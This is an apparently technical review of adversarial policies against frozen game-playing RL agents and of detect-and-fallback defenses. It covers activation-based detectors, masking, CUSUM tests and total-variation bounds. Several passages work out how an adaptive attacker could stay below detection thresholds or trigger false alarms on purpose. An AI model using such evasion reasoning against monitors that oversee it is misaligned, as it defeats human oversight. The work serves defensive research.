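# Whether adaptive adversarial policies defeat detect-and-fallback defenses in competitive games

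## Adversarial policies, opponent detectors and fallback policies

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever earned more. The result is a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For two-player games the usual training method is self-play, in which the agent practises against current or older versions of itself and its training partners. Self-play has produced agents that outplay human champions at Go, but it has also left some agents with odd gaps in their competence. An adversarial policy is an opponent's policy trained to exploit the gaps of one particular agent, the victim, using only legal moves in the game.

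A defender can train the victim further against such opponents, which is called adversarial retraining. Alternatively, the defender can leave the victim's policy unchanged and add a detector that monitors the game. If the opponent's play looks abnormal, the victim switches to a more cautious fallback policy. The main policy, detector, fallback policy and switching rule together make up a detect-and-fallback defense. This approach is attractive because the best-known adversarial policies behave bizarrely, so they should be easy to detect. It is unclear how well the defense works when the attacker also trains against the detector.

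### The game and the frozen victim

The standard model is the two-player Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, write it as

$$M = (S, (A_\alpha, A_\nu), T, (R_\alpha, R_\nu)),$$

where $\alpha$ marks the attacker and $\nu$ the victim. $S$ is the set of states, for instance the positions and velocities of two simulated robots. $A_\alpha$ and $A_\nu$ are the actions open to each side. The transition function $T$ gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both players' actions, and $R_\alpha$ and $R_\nu$ are the rewards. Each player wants the largest possible sum of rewards, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In a zero-sum game $R_\nu = -R_\alpha$, so whatever one side gains the other loses.

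Shapley proved that a zero-sum game of this kind has a value $v^*$, the result that each side can secure by playing optimally. An individual policy has a security value too: the result it guarantees whatever the opponent does. Its exploitability is the shortfall between the two, which Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, define for a policy $\pi$ as

$$\delta(\pi) = v^* - v(\pi, b(\pi)),$$

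where $b(\pi)$ is the best response, the opponent's policy that hurts $\pi$ most.

A policy can do well against ordinary opponents and still be highly exploitable. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives a small example, a game that alternates between two states, with $\gamma = 0.9$. In one state the players play matching pennies for a stake of 1. In the other, the row player's payoffs are 0 and 3 in the top row and 2 and −1 in the bottom row. The row player picks the top row 80% of the time in both states. Against one careless column player, this policy earns 6.71, well above the game's value of 4.74. But a column player who has noticed the 80% habit can hold it to −0.6 in the first state and 0.4 in the second, for a discounted total of −1.26. The policy's exploitability is therefore 6, which no record of its games against the careless opponent would reveal.

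Now suppose the victim has stopped learning. This is a realistic assumption. Gleave and colleagues point out that in safety-critical work developers normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *SUB-PLAY*, give the case of a manufacturer that ships drones or legged robots with fixed policies and updates them every few months or years; one successful attacker then threatens every customer. Once the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ is fixed, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the scenery. The two-player game collapses into a Markov decision process, the one-player problem that ordinary reinforcement learning solves:

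$$M_\alpha = (S, A_\alpha, T_\alpha, R'_\alpha),$$

$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, s') = R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu, s'), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s).$$

The last term means the victim's action is drawn at random from its policy in state $s$. The attacker doesn't need to know $\pi_\nu$, only to play against it and observe the results. The optimal policies in $M_\alpha$ are the best responses to the victim.

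### The original attack

Gleave and colleagues tested adversarial policies in four games in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In You Shall Not Pass, two humanoid robots start face to face, and the runner wins by reaching a finish line while the blocker wins by stopping the runner. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. In Sumo Humans, a player wins if it is still standing after the other falls, and Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots. Other researchers had already trained the victim policies by self-play for 680 to 1,360 million time steps.

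The attackers trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm, for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victims' training. They had black-box access, meaning they could play against the victim but could not inspect its network. They received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. Training one attacker took about eight hours on four processor cores.

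In You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker won 86% of games, compared with 47% for a normally trained opponent. It never stood up, but lay on the ground in a contorted position while the runner fell over without being touched. Lying down loses immediately in Sumo Humans, so there the attacker learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two other victims the attacker did worse than normally trained opponents had. The attack performed poorly in Sumo Ants, and Gleave and colleagues suspect this is because the attacker controls fewer joint positions there.

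The attacker won because training had selected body positions that worked against the victim. A victim that could not see those positions beat the same attacker nearly every time. Strange behavior alone was not enough, since an opponent that moved at random, or not at all, won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games.

Gleave and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the internal activations of the victim's network during games against a normal opponent, and the activations that the attacker caused were far less probable under this model. A detector could use that difference, but in Sumo Humans the activations caused by two other normal opponents were as improbable as those caused by the random opponent. The attackers adopted contorted poses because these won games. Their reward did not penalise odd behaviour, so training gave them no incentive to find a subtler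 way of winning, and the experiment does not show whether one exists.

### The parts of the defense

Some detectors take the opponent's moves as input. Others use the victim's network activations, or its states and actions. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) uses the victim's states and actions to detect backdoors, which are hidden faults that someone plants during training and later triggers through an opponent's moves. The detector computes an abnormality score from its input and compares the score with a threshold. A switching rule then uses the result to choose the policy for the next move.

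Mridul, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs*, describe a system called OPS-DeMo that has all of these parts in a simple form. It was not built against attackers, but its arithmetic is easy to follow. The system stores a few policies that the other player might be using and keeps a running error for each. When the other player takes an action to which a stored policy gives probability $p$, the observed error is $1 - p$, so unlikely moves score high. Even a player who follows the stored policy faithfully makes some unlikely moves, and the system therefore subtracts an allowance at every step:

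$$d = \alpha\, e_f + (1-\alpha)\, e_{nf}, \qquad e_f = \sum_j p_j(1-p_j), \qquad e_{nf} = \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

Here $e_f$ is the average error of a player who follows the policy, $e_{nf}$ is the average error of one who chooses among the $n$ actions uniformly at random, and $\alpha$ sets the strictness (this $\alpha$ is unrelated to the attacker's label above). The running error can't fall below zero, so a long period of following the policy doesn't delay detection of a later change. When the error for the currently assumed policy reaches the threshold, the system instead assumes the stored policy with the lowest error and plays the response trained for it.

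For example, with four actions, a stored policy that gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and $\alpha = 0.9$, the allowance is about 0.51. The likely move lowers the error by about 0.21, and any unlikely move raises it by about 0.39. A player who follows the stored policy makes unlikely moves 30% of the time. A player who makes them 34% of the time still causes no upward drift in the error, and can make them when they do the most damage. The uniform-random assumption behind $e_{nf}$ is also weak, because an attacker who has trained against the system is especially unlikely to choose actions uniformly at random.

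Mridul and colleagues tested OPS-DeMo in a grid-world hunt, where it raised the mean reward per episode to 90.0, from 60.1 for a single policy without a detector. The other player switched on a schedule between two policies already stored in the system, and gained nothing by hiding the switch. A stricter setting identified the current policy more accurately but, as they note, risks more false positives. Every detection threshold involves this tradeoff. *BehaviorGuard* (2026), another backdoor defense, reports how many attacks the detector catches when the false positive rate is fixed at 1%.

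A switching rule can work without explicitly classifying the opponent. *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) describes one version that classifies the opponent and then selects a pretrained policy, and another that learns which policy to select directly from reward.

The choice of fallback matters. An equilibrium policy would be ideal because its security value equals the value of the game, but a defender who had one would have little reason to play anything else against an attacker. Practical fallbacks have drawbacks. Masking, for example, replaces the opponent's observed position with a fixed value. This removes the channel that the MuJoCo attackers used, but it also prevents the defender from seeing where other opponents are.

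A victim that switches to a fallback policy also needs a rule for whether it can switch back. Control engineers have faced this question in the Simplex architecture, where a decision module hands control from a high-performance controller to a safer baseline when danger approaches. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) reports that the baseline keeps control permanently in the traditional design, and adds a way to return control to the high-performance controller. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) permits the return only after the system has had time to stabilise. In a game, the opponent may want the switch to happen. If the switch is permanent, the victim loses its main policy for the rest of the game after one false alarm. Letting the victim switch back, however, allows an attacker to misbehave, wait for the alarm to lapse, and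 start again.

### One fixed policy with memory

From the attacker's side of the board, all this machinery changes surprisingly little. The main policy is frozen, and so are the fallback, the detector and the switching rule. What the defense adds is memory: the victim's next move now depends on the current state and also on what the detector has stored about the game so far. Call the stored part $m$. It might hold a running score, an alarm flag and a timer. After every step a fixed rule $f$ updates it, and the defended victim plays

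$$\pi_D(\cdot \mid s, m) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{main}}(\cdot \mid s) & \text{if } m \text{ records no alarm,} \\ \pi_{\text{fallback}}(\cdot \mid s) & \text{if it does.} \end{cases}$$

This is a single policy. The earlier reduction goes through again with the pair $(s, m)$ in place of $s$:

$$T_D(s', m' \mid s, m, a_\alpha) = \sum_{a_\nu} \pi_D(a_\nu \mid s, m)\, T(s' \mid s, a_\alpha, a_\nu)\, \mathbf{1}[m' = f(m, s, a_\alpha, a_\nu, s')],$$

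where the last factor is 1 if $m'$ is the correct update and 0 otherwise. Garrido-Merchán proves the general statement: opponents with fixed policies and finite memory present the learner with a Markov decision process over states and memories together. Zhu and Lin (2025), in *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games*, prove a sharper result for opponents who remember only the last $K$ steps. A player who also remembers $K$ steps can achieve a best response, and need not randomise.

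Tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma is a simple analogue of a detect-and-fallback defense. It cooperates until the other player defects, then defects until the other player cooperates again. Its detector therefore has one bit of memory, and its fallback is harsher than its default policy but reversible. Garrido-Merchán models playing against it as a decision process with two states and solves it for $\gamma = 0.6$. Steady cooperation earns 7.5 and steady defection 6.5, but the best response earns 7.81 by alternating between defecting and cooperating while being punished. Against grim trigger, which never cooperates again after a defection, defecting earns only 6.5, so cooperation is better. The analogy is limited because punishment in the prisoner's dilemma hurts both sides, whereas in a zero-sum game a fallback can deter an attacker only by being hard to beat.

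An attacker who has the detector's code and can observe its inputs can compute $m$ during play and treat it as one more observation. Without the code, $m$ is hidden and the problem becomes partially observable, which makes it harder but doesn't change the attacker's objective. The reward doesn't need a separate term for avoiding detection, because wins and losses already provide the training signal. If alarms lead to defeats, training pushes the attacker away from whatever triggers them. If the fallback is easier to beat, training pushes the attacker towards triggering alarms.

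*Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (Casper, Killian and colleagues, 2022) provides some evidence on how much inside knowledge helps an attacker, though it concerns knowledge of the victim's network rather than of a detector. In a simulated football game, some attackers had a live view of the victim's internal activations. The best of these did as well after 5 million training steps as black-box attackers did after 50 million. Inside knowledge therefore cut the training needed roughly tenfold, but attackers could reach the same level without it. Memory in the victim does not in itself prevent attacks either, since the victims that Gleave and colleagues attacked in Kick and Defend and both sumo games already had recurrent networks, which carry information from step to step.

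The reduction guarantees that a best response exists and makes reinforcement learning a sensible way to look for it, but it doesn't guarantee that training will find it or that it will win often, so the defense may still work. Even a perfect attacker gains little if every exploit of the main policy requires visibly abnormal play and the fallback is hard to exploit. Zhu and Lin show that when an opponent randomly picks one of several limited-memory strategies before play starts, the best response may need unlimited memory and is computationally hard to find. This suggests that a defender can make the attacker's search harder by keeping several detectors and picking one at random for each game. If the victim keeps learning, the attacker faces a changing problem and the reduction no longer applies.

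A fixed attacker is an adversarial policy trained before the defense existed and left unchanged, while an adaptive attacker trains against the defended victim, including its detector. Beating a fixed attacker is a weak test of a defense. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), an attacker that had won over 99% of its games lost all 1,600 once the victim had a hand-written rule against the one trick it relied on. Only an adaptive attacker approximates the best response to the defended victim, so only its results are good evidence of how exploitable that victim is.

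### What would count as defeating the defense

An adaptive attacker might evade the detector by keeping the detection score below the threshold while exploiting the main policy. It might instead trigger the detector on purpose and exploit the weaker fallback (a false-alarm attack). The same training run can discover either attack or a mixture of the two. A defender also has to consider whether the detector and fallback work better than adversarial retraining that takes the same effort.

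Defeat is a matter of degree, and judging it takes three measurements. The most obvious is the win rate of the best attacker anyone has found against the defended victim. This should be compared with the win rates against an undefended victim and against a victim that always plays the fallback policy. If the defended victim loses as often as the undefended one, the detector has not made it more secure. If the fallback alone resists attack just as well as the full defense, the detector only helps the victim play better against other opponents.

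A low exploitability figure here may be too low, because a trained attacker gives only a lower bound. Timbers and colleagues checked how tight the bound is in games where the exact value is known. In Leduc poker, a very small version of poker, their neural-network attacker recovered 86% of the exact value against a player who acts at random. In a large version of Texas hold'em, it recovered only 69% against a player who always calls, even though that is one of the crudest weaknesses a poker player can have.

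The win rate of normal opponents measures how much the defense weakens the victim against them, because a false alarm makes the victim switch to its weaker fallback policy. A victim that always plays its fallback has no detector to fool, but it may still play poorly.

A defense can also be judged by how much training an attacker needs to beat it. Timbers and colleagues argue for this measure with a chess example. A strong program that loses to one very clever line of play is, in theory, as exploitable as a program that always resigns, but it is obviously the better player, and the amount of training needed to beat each would show this. The baseline is the original attack's 20 million training steps. A defense that raised this to 2 billion would have achieved something even if the attacker still won 86% of games at the end. How much it achieved would depend on who can practise against the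 victim, and how often. Casper and colleagues observe that a developer who offers a system only through an interface can cap the number of steps an outsider gets. Anyone who has a copy of the victim and its detector can keep training for as long as they can pay for the computing.

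## Experiments that detect an adversarial opponent and switch behaviour

The experiments supporting detect-and-fallback defenses use fixed attackers, mostly the few policies that Gleave and colleagues trained and published. These experiments can show whether a detector recognises a known attack early enough to matter, and whether switching behaviour then helps.

### How the attack looks from inside the victim

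The statistical model that Gleave and colleagues fitted to the victim's activations was a Gaussian mixture, which describes a cloud of data points as a sum of overlapping bell-shaped clusters. They recorded 128 activations at every time step, for 20,000 steps against each opponent, and fitted the mixture to those from games against one normal opponent:

$$p(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{20} w_k\, \mathcal{N}(x;\, \mu_k, \Sigma_k).$$

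Here $x$ is the vector of 128 activations, and cluster $k$ has weight $w_k$, centre $\mu_k$ and shape $\Sigma_k$. The fitted model gives any new vector a log-likelihood, $\log p(x)$, which is low when the network is in a state that games against this opponent rarely produce. They tried between 5 and 80 clusters. Twenty ranked first or second for every victim in every game, on fit to held-out data and on a criterion that penalises extra parameters.

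The adversarial policies scored lowest, and random play scored only slightly higher. In most of the games, two normal opponents not used in the fitting scored almost as high as held-out data from the familiar opponent. In those games, a threshold between the normal and adversarial scores would flag the adversary without flagging normal opponents.

Sumo Humans was the exception, because a threshold that caught the attacker with any margin would also have flagged two ordinary wrestlers. This is probably because the mixture was fitted to play against a single opponent, and normal sumo wrestlers differ from each other more than normal goalkeepers do. Fitting the model to several opponents would probably help, but it would also give an attacker a wider range of play that doesn't look odd. The scores are also averages over thousands of steps, whereas a detector has to decide within one game.

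### Blinding the victim

Masking began as a diagnostic. Gleave and colleagues wanted to know whether their attackers won by getting in the victim's way or by being seen, so they masked the victim, with a typical starting position as the fixed value, and changed nothing else. In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker then won this share of games:

| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the masked runner |
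|---|---|---|
| Adversarial policy | 86% | about 1% |
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |

The trend was similar in the other games. Masking almost completely removes this attack, raising the runner's win rate against the adversary by 85 percentage points, but it lowers the win rate against an ordinary blocker by 31 points. A runner that had to choose one setting permanently should use the mask only if more than 31/(31 + 85), or about 27%, of its opponents were this adversary.

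A detector reduces the extra losses that masking causes against a normal blocker. Suppose it classified the opponent at the start of the game, masking by mistake in a share $f$ of games against the normal blocker and missing the attacker in a share $m$ of games against it. The normal blocker would win $47 + 31f$ percent of the time and the attacker $1 + 85m$ percent. With 5% errors of each kind, that comes to about 49% and 5%, close to the runner's best results of 47% and 1%. Real detectors need time to classify the opponent, though, and masking does little for a runner that is already toppling when the attacker is detected.

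The 1% figure understates how often an attacker could beat the masked runner, which can't see its opponent. Gleave and colleagues used the same adversary against both runners, and it had learned to win by how its movements looked to the runner. They didn't train an adversary against the masked runner. Such an adversary would gain nothing from contortions, but it could stand in the way. The normal blocker already wins 78% of games against the masked runner, so the best response to that runner wins at least 78% of the time.

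### Detecting and masking in Kick and Defend

In 2023, Caulfield Curley, Mason and Mannion at the University of Galway combined a detector with the mask in *A Classification Based Approach to Identifying and Mitigating Adversarial Behaviours*. They gave the kicker in Kick and Defend a classifier that labels the goalkeeper as normal or adversarial during the game. If the label is "adversarial", the kicker ignores the goalkeeper's movements from then on.

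The researchers used only existing players. The three kickers and three normal goalkeepers were published self-play policies, and the three adversarial goalkeepers came from Gleave and colleagues. Every kicker played every goalkeeper 500 times, giving 4,500 games against each type of goalkeeper. At each time step, the researchers saved the kicker's observation (384 numbers, such as joint angles, the ball's position and forces) and the 128 activations it produced in the kicker's network.

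Their first detectors classified the opponent from the activations at a single time step. The best of four standard classifiers, a random forest, was right 71% of the time on test data and 99.9% on its training data, so it had largely memorised the training data. The other three were right 57% to 65% of the time. Even these figures may overstate how well the detectors worked. Games against adversarial goalkeepers last 296 steps on average, compared with 184 for normal ones, so unless the sample was balanced, about 62% of all steps come from adversarial games. Labelling every step "adversarial" would then be nearly as accurate as the three weaker classifiers. The forest also mislabelled many normal goalkeepers, so a kicker that relied on it would often use the mask unnecessarily.

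The second detector, which classified whole games, was much more accurate. It was a small LSTM, a kind of recurrent network, with 100 units and default settings, trained for ten passes through the data. It classified 98.0% of games correctly from activations and 98.4% from observations. Game length could account for some of that accuracy, since long games are more often adversarial. Still, the improvement from 71% suggests that the attack shows mainly in how play develops over time, so an attacker that matched normal play at each individual step would not necessarily evade this detector.

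A kicker can't wait for the end of the game, so Caulfield Curley and colleagues ran the same network live. After each step $t$ the LSTM reads everything so far and outputs a number $y_t$ between 0 (adversarial) and 1 (normal). The detector averages the last 35 outputs,

$$\bar{y}_t = \frac{1}{35}\sum_{i=0}^{34} y_{t-i},$$

and compares the average with two thresholds. Below the lower one the verdict is "adversarial", above the upper one it is "normal", and in between the detector waits for another step. The first verdict is final.

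Raising the upper threshold reduces wrong verdicts but delays correct ones. In a trial on 250 recorded games, using activations and a lower threshold of 0.05, an upper threshold of 0.7 gave 163 correct verdicts by the time 40% of the game had passed, while 0.8 gave 109. By the end, 0.7 had given seven wrong verdicts. The 0.8 threshold had given one, with 244 correct and five games undecided. Caulfield Curley and colleagues chose 0.8. They seem to have chosen it using the same games that supply their 97.6% accuracy figure for live classification, which makes that figure a little optimistic. Three of the five undecided games had ended in fewer than 40 steps, which left little data to average.

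The detector identified adversarial goalkeepers early, after an average of 36% of the game with activations and 30% with observations, or between 80 and 100 steps in a game of median length. It took longer to clear normal goalkeepers (64% of the game with activations), but that delay is harmless because the kicker keeps playing its main policy until the detector raises an alarm. The early detections also show that the adversarial goalkeepers' behaviour is abnormal long before the kicker fails, so the attack doesn't rely on one sudden move.

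### Results with the detector in play

The next test put the detector inside the kicker for fresh games, again 4,500 against each type of goalkeeper. Here are the verdicts:

| Detector input | Goalkeeper | Correct | Wrong | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Adversarial | 90.4% | 0% | 9.6% |
| Observations | Normal | 98.1% | 0% | 1.9% |
| Activations | Adversarial | 92.4% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
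| Activations | Normal | 95.3% | 2.6% | 1.9% |

The detector doesn't trigger the mask while it is undecided, so an undecided game against an attacker is as bad for the kicker as a wrong verdict. If undecided games are also counted as misses, the detector missed 9.6% of attacks when it used observations and 7.6% when it used activations.

The published accounts differ on the thresholds. The workshop paper gives 0.15 and 0.95 for observations in this test, and 0.05 and 0.9 for activations. *Know Your Enemy* (Caulfield Curley, Mason and Mannion, 2023), a two-page abstract of the same study, prints the same table of verdicts but mentions only 0.05 and 0.8. In the workshop paper, those are the thresholds for the earlier trial on recorded activations, and the trial on recorded observations used an upper threshold of 0.975. The abstract probably merges two experiments, so the workshop paper is the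 safer guide for anyone repeating the test.

To react to an alarm, the kicker stores the goalkeeper's position at the start of each game and substitutes it for the real one in every step after the verdict. There is no way back to the main policy until the next game. Across the nine pairings of kicker and adversarial goalkeeper, the kicker's win rates were:

| Kicker | Average | Lowest pairing | Highest pairing |
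|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 55.3% | 24.8% | 65.2% |
| Masks after an alarm from observations | 72.1% | 58.8% | 81.4% |
| Masks after an alarm from activations | 72.5% | 63.2% | 84.8% |

The share of games the kicker fails to win drops from 44.7% to about 28%, and the worst pairing improves far more than the average. The two inputs perform about equally well. Caulfield Curley and colleagues count this in favour of activations, because a self-driving car won't get exact joint angles for every pedestrian but can always read its own network's activations.

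A better detector might not raise the kicker's 72% win rate much. Gleave and colleagues found that a goalkeeper that moves at random, or not at all, wins 30% to 50% of games in Kick and Defend, so 72% is at least as good as kickers normally do against such a goalkeeper. Some of the recorded games last a single step because the kicker falls over immediately.

However, the same comparison makes the attack look weak. Undefended kickers failed to win 44.7% of games on average, which is within the range for a motionless goalkeeper. This is partly because Gleave and colleagues trained each adversarial goalkeeper to beat one kicker, and only three of the nine pairings matched it with that kicker. The pairing in which the kicker won 24.8% of games is a better guide to what a serious attack can do, and the average probably understates both the danger of the attack and the benefit of the defense.

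Caulfield Curley and colleagues didn't test a kicker that wears the mask from the first step, so it is unclear how many games the kicker loses while waiting for the detector to decide. They also report the defended kicker's win rates only against adversarial goalkeepers. This second omission matters less because false alarms are rare. With activations, the mask goes on by mistake in 2.6% of games against normal goalkeepers, so even if every mistake turned a win into a loss, the kicker's win rate would fall by 2.6 percentage points. With observations, there were no false alarms.

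### Six goalkeepers

The false alarm rate applies only to opponents the detector had already seen. It was trained on games with three normal and three adversarial goalkeepers, then tested on new games with the same six. A network that had merely learned to recognise those six individuals would have scored just as well, and 9,000 games with only six goalkeepers can't rule this out. A simple check would have been to leave one adversarial and one normal goalkeeper out of the training data and test on those. The sumo result above is a reason to expect more false alarms on unfamiliar normal goalkeepers.

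On the adversarial side, some indirect evidence suggests that the detector had learned something more general. Caulfield Curley and colleagues added 500 games against a goalkeeper that moved at random and retrained the detector with three labels. It still separated normal play from the other two kinds, but with activations it told random and adversarial goalkeepers apart only 68% of the time. It therefore seems to detect fairly generic disorder, which should help it catch a new attacker that also moves erratically but not one that doesn't. The researchers argue that confusing random with adversarial play is harmless because a masked kicker ignores a random goalkeeper, which seems right for this game.

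They also shuffled each of the 384 observed quantities in turn to see which ones the detector depended on. No single quantity changed the accuracy by more than about one percentage point, although knee, abdomen and shoulder rotations were among those that mattered most. The evidence is evidently spread over many measurements, and an attacker couldn't hide by correcting one joint. (Shuffling one quantity at a time does underrate those that have near-duplicates elsewhere in the list.)

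A player's observation in these games also includes its own body, so the detector may partly be recognising a kicker that has begun to stumble. If so, an attacker would need to keep both its own movements and the kicker's looking normal, which is harder when its aim is to make the kicker fail.

Caulfield Curley and colleagues propose, as future work, penalising the attacker during training each time a classifier like theirs recognises it. They expect this to produce something like feinting in sport. The improved attacker could then be used to train a better defender, and so on. None of the three appears to have published such an experiment between 2024 and 2026.

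### Detectors since 2023

Later work has advanced detection more than switching behaviour. PolicyGuard, the backdoor detector by Guo and Huang, also works on the MuJoCo games and scores every step as it happens. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an uncertainty estimate with each prediction, to 20,000 games of normal play. Uncertainty rises when the victim's states and actions are unlike any in those games. The model needs complete games as input, so Guo and Huang append the endings of stored games to the moves played so far, discard the most extreme of the resulting uncertainties, and average the rest.

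Guo and Huang measure success by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal step gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. PolicyGuard reaches 0.896 in You Shall Not Pass, 0.881 in Sumo Humans and 0.859 on average over four two-player games. The tests used different policies from those used to fit the model, so the results are better evidence of generalisation than the Galway accuracy figures. But the task is easier in one respect, because a triggered backdoor makes the victim lose as fast as it can. Guo and Huang test only detection, without a fallback policy.

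Scores at this level would not be enough to control a one-way switch step by step. In a further test on two Atari games, PolicyGuard wrongly flagged about 10% of normal steps. At that rate, a normal game of 200 steps would contain about 20 false alarms, and the first would already have triggered the mask. The 35-step average in the Galway study is a simple remedy, but its thresholds come from trial and error and carry no guarantee. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) offers a more principled remedy. Its sequential tests check, move by move, whether play is consistent with a benchmark such as an equilibrium or a specified target policy, and their statistical guarantees hold even when the number of observations is not fixed in advance. But someone has to specify the benchmark, which is difficult for a game-playing agent when the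 benchmark is how normal goalkeepers play.

Outside the robot games, Samaddar, Potteiger and Koutsoukos (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*, tested a monitor combined with a change of policy. Their agent defends a simulated computer network with three subnets. During training, the monitor estimates the probability of each next state given the current state and defensive action. In use, it flags any transition whose estimated probability falls below a threshold. One attacker takes over the subnets one at a time, another heads straight for the critical server, and a third starts like the first but switches to the second's strategy at a random moment. Samaddar and colleagues report that reacting to the monitor's flags improved the agent's overall performance. All the attackers follow scripts, so none could respond to detection.

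*Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) lets the opponent know how the detector works. Its zero-sum test includes an anomaly detector and a cautious fallback that picks the action with the best worst-case outcome. However, the players are planning programs in a small repeated matrix game, which is very different from neural networks controlling humanoid robots.

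## How much an opponent can gain while looking normal

Unlike the attackers in those experiments, an adaptive attacker has a reason to look normal. We can partly work out how much of its advantage it must give up to do so from probability theory, without any training runs, because an opponent that wins far more often than usual must produce a different mix of games.

### Winning as evidence

Suppose someone writes down every state and every move of a game, and call the result the record. Against a fixed victim, a normal opponent produces records with some probability distribution $P$, and an adversarial opponent produces them with another distribution $Q$. The total variation distance between the two is the largest gap in the probability they give to any event $E$:

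$$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q) = \max_E \,\lvert Q(E) - P(E) \rvert.$$

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. "The opponent wins" is one such event, since the record settles who won. It follows that

$$Q(\text{win}) - P(\text{win}) \le \mathrm{TV}(P, Q).$$

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker won 86% of games and the normal blocker won 47%, so the distance between their records is at least 0.39.

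$\mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$ also limits detection. A test that reads whole records flags some set of them. Its true-positive rate is the probability of that set under $Q$, and its false-positive rate is the probability under $P$. The largest difference any test can achieve between these rates is exactly $\mathrm{TV}(P, Q)$. An opponent that no test can distinguish from a normal one therefore wins exactly as often as the normal one. If an opponent gains 39 percentage points, some test has a true-positive rate at least 39 points above its false-positive rate.

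That test may be no more than checking who won. Flagging every opponent that wins gives a true-positive rate of 86% and a false-positive rate of 47%. The gap is 39 points, but the test is useless in practice because it flags so many normal opponents. A defender who tolerates 5% false positives could flag a random tenth or so of the games it loses, which would catch the attacker 9% of the time. The two win rates alone don't guarantee anything better. An ideal attacker's wins would look exactly like a normal opponent's wins, and its losses exactly like a normal opponent's losses, but it would win more often. The distance would then be exactly 0.39, and only the result of the game would help the defender detect the attacker. This ideal attacker may not exist in a given game, because it would have to control the victim's random choices and the physics as well as its own moves. A real attacker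 has to use more unusual moves to win as often.

Repeated play helps the defender more. Suppose the victim plays the same opponent 20 times and flags it if it wins at least 14 games, which means the victim must lose at least 14 games before flagging anyone. If the games are independent, this rule catches the attacker that wins 86% of the time in about 98% of cases, and wrongly flags the opponent that wins 47% of the time in about 3% of cases.

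### Why the bound protects less than it seems to

The bound applies to finished games, but a fallback policy has to start before the game is lost. An attacker could copy a normal opponent until it reaches a position that the victim handles badly, and only then play differently. Up to that point, the distance between its game records and a normal opponent's is zero. The full 0.39 accumulates in the last few moves, when switching policies may no longer help.

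The victim also sees only part of the state. In the MuJoCo games described by Gleave and colleagues, each robot observes the positions of its opponent's joints but observes contact forces only for its own body. Ignoring part of a record never increases the distance between two distributions and often reduces it. *Discovering Imperfectly Observable Adversarial Actions using Anomaly Detection* (Petrova, Horak and colleagues, 2020) gives an example outside games. An intruder uploads stolen files through the same Dropbox folder as the computer's legitimate user. The defender sees only the total uploaded each hour, which could come from a busy user alone or from a quiet user plus the intruder.

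Real detectors are also worse than the best possible test. For teams of cooperating agents, Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2025), in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, propose a detector that predicts each agent's next action as a bell-shaped cloud with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. It scores the actual action $a$ by its distance from the centre:

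$$z = -\tfrac{1}{2}(a-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(a-\mu).$$

If the prediction is right, the average score is $-d/2$ in every situation, where $d$ is the number of action dimensions, so a lasting shift in the average is a sign of attack. But the score depends only on an action's distance from the prediction, not its direction. An attacker could keep the distance typical and always choose the most damaging direction. The records would then differ greatly from normal ones while the average score stayed normal.

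Finally, many kinds of opponents count as normal, and an attacker needs to resemble only one of them. If the defender must tolerate an honest opponent that wins 70% of games, an attacker can copy that opponent and win 70% without standing out. New opponents make detection harder still, because the 14-out-of-20 rule would flag an honest newcomer with the same 70% win rate about 61% of the time. Widening the definition of normal would avoid these false alarms but, as with the sumo wrestlers, would also let attackers win more without being flagged.

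### How long detection takes

To switch policies in time, the defender has to test during the game. At each step $t$, the detector can compare how probable the new observation $x_t$ is under attack ($q$) and under normal play ($p$), given everything so far:

$$\ell_t = \log \frac{q(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})}{p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})}.$$

This is the log-likelihood ratio. Positive values favour the hypothesis of an attack, and the values for successive steps add up. The standard way to use them is the cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running score

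$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + \ell_t)$$

and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold $h$. As in OPS-DeMo, the floor at zero means that earlier good behaviour earns no credit.

The score's average growth under attack is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence per step,

$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_x q(x) \log \frac{q(x)}{p(x)},$$

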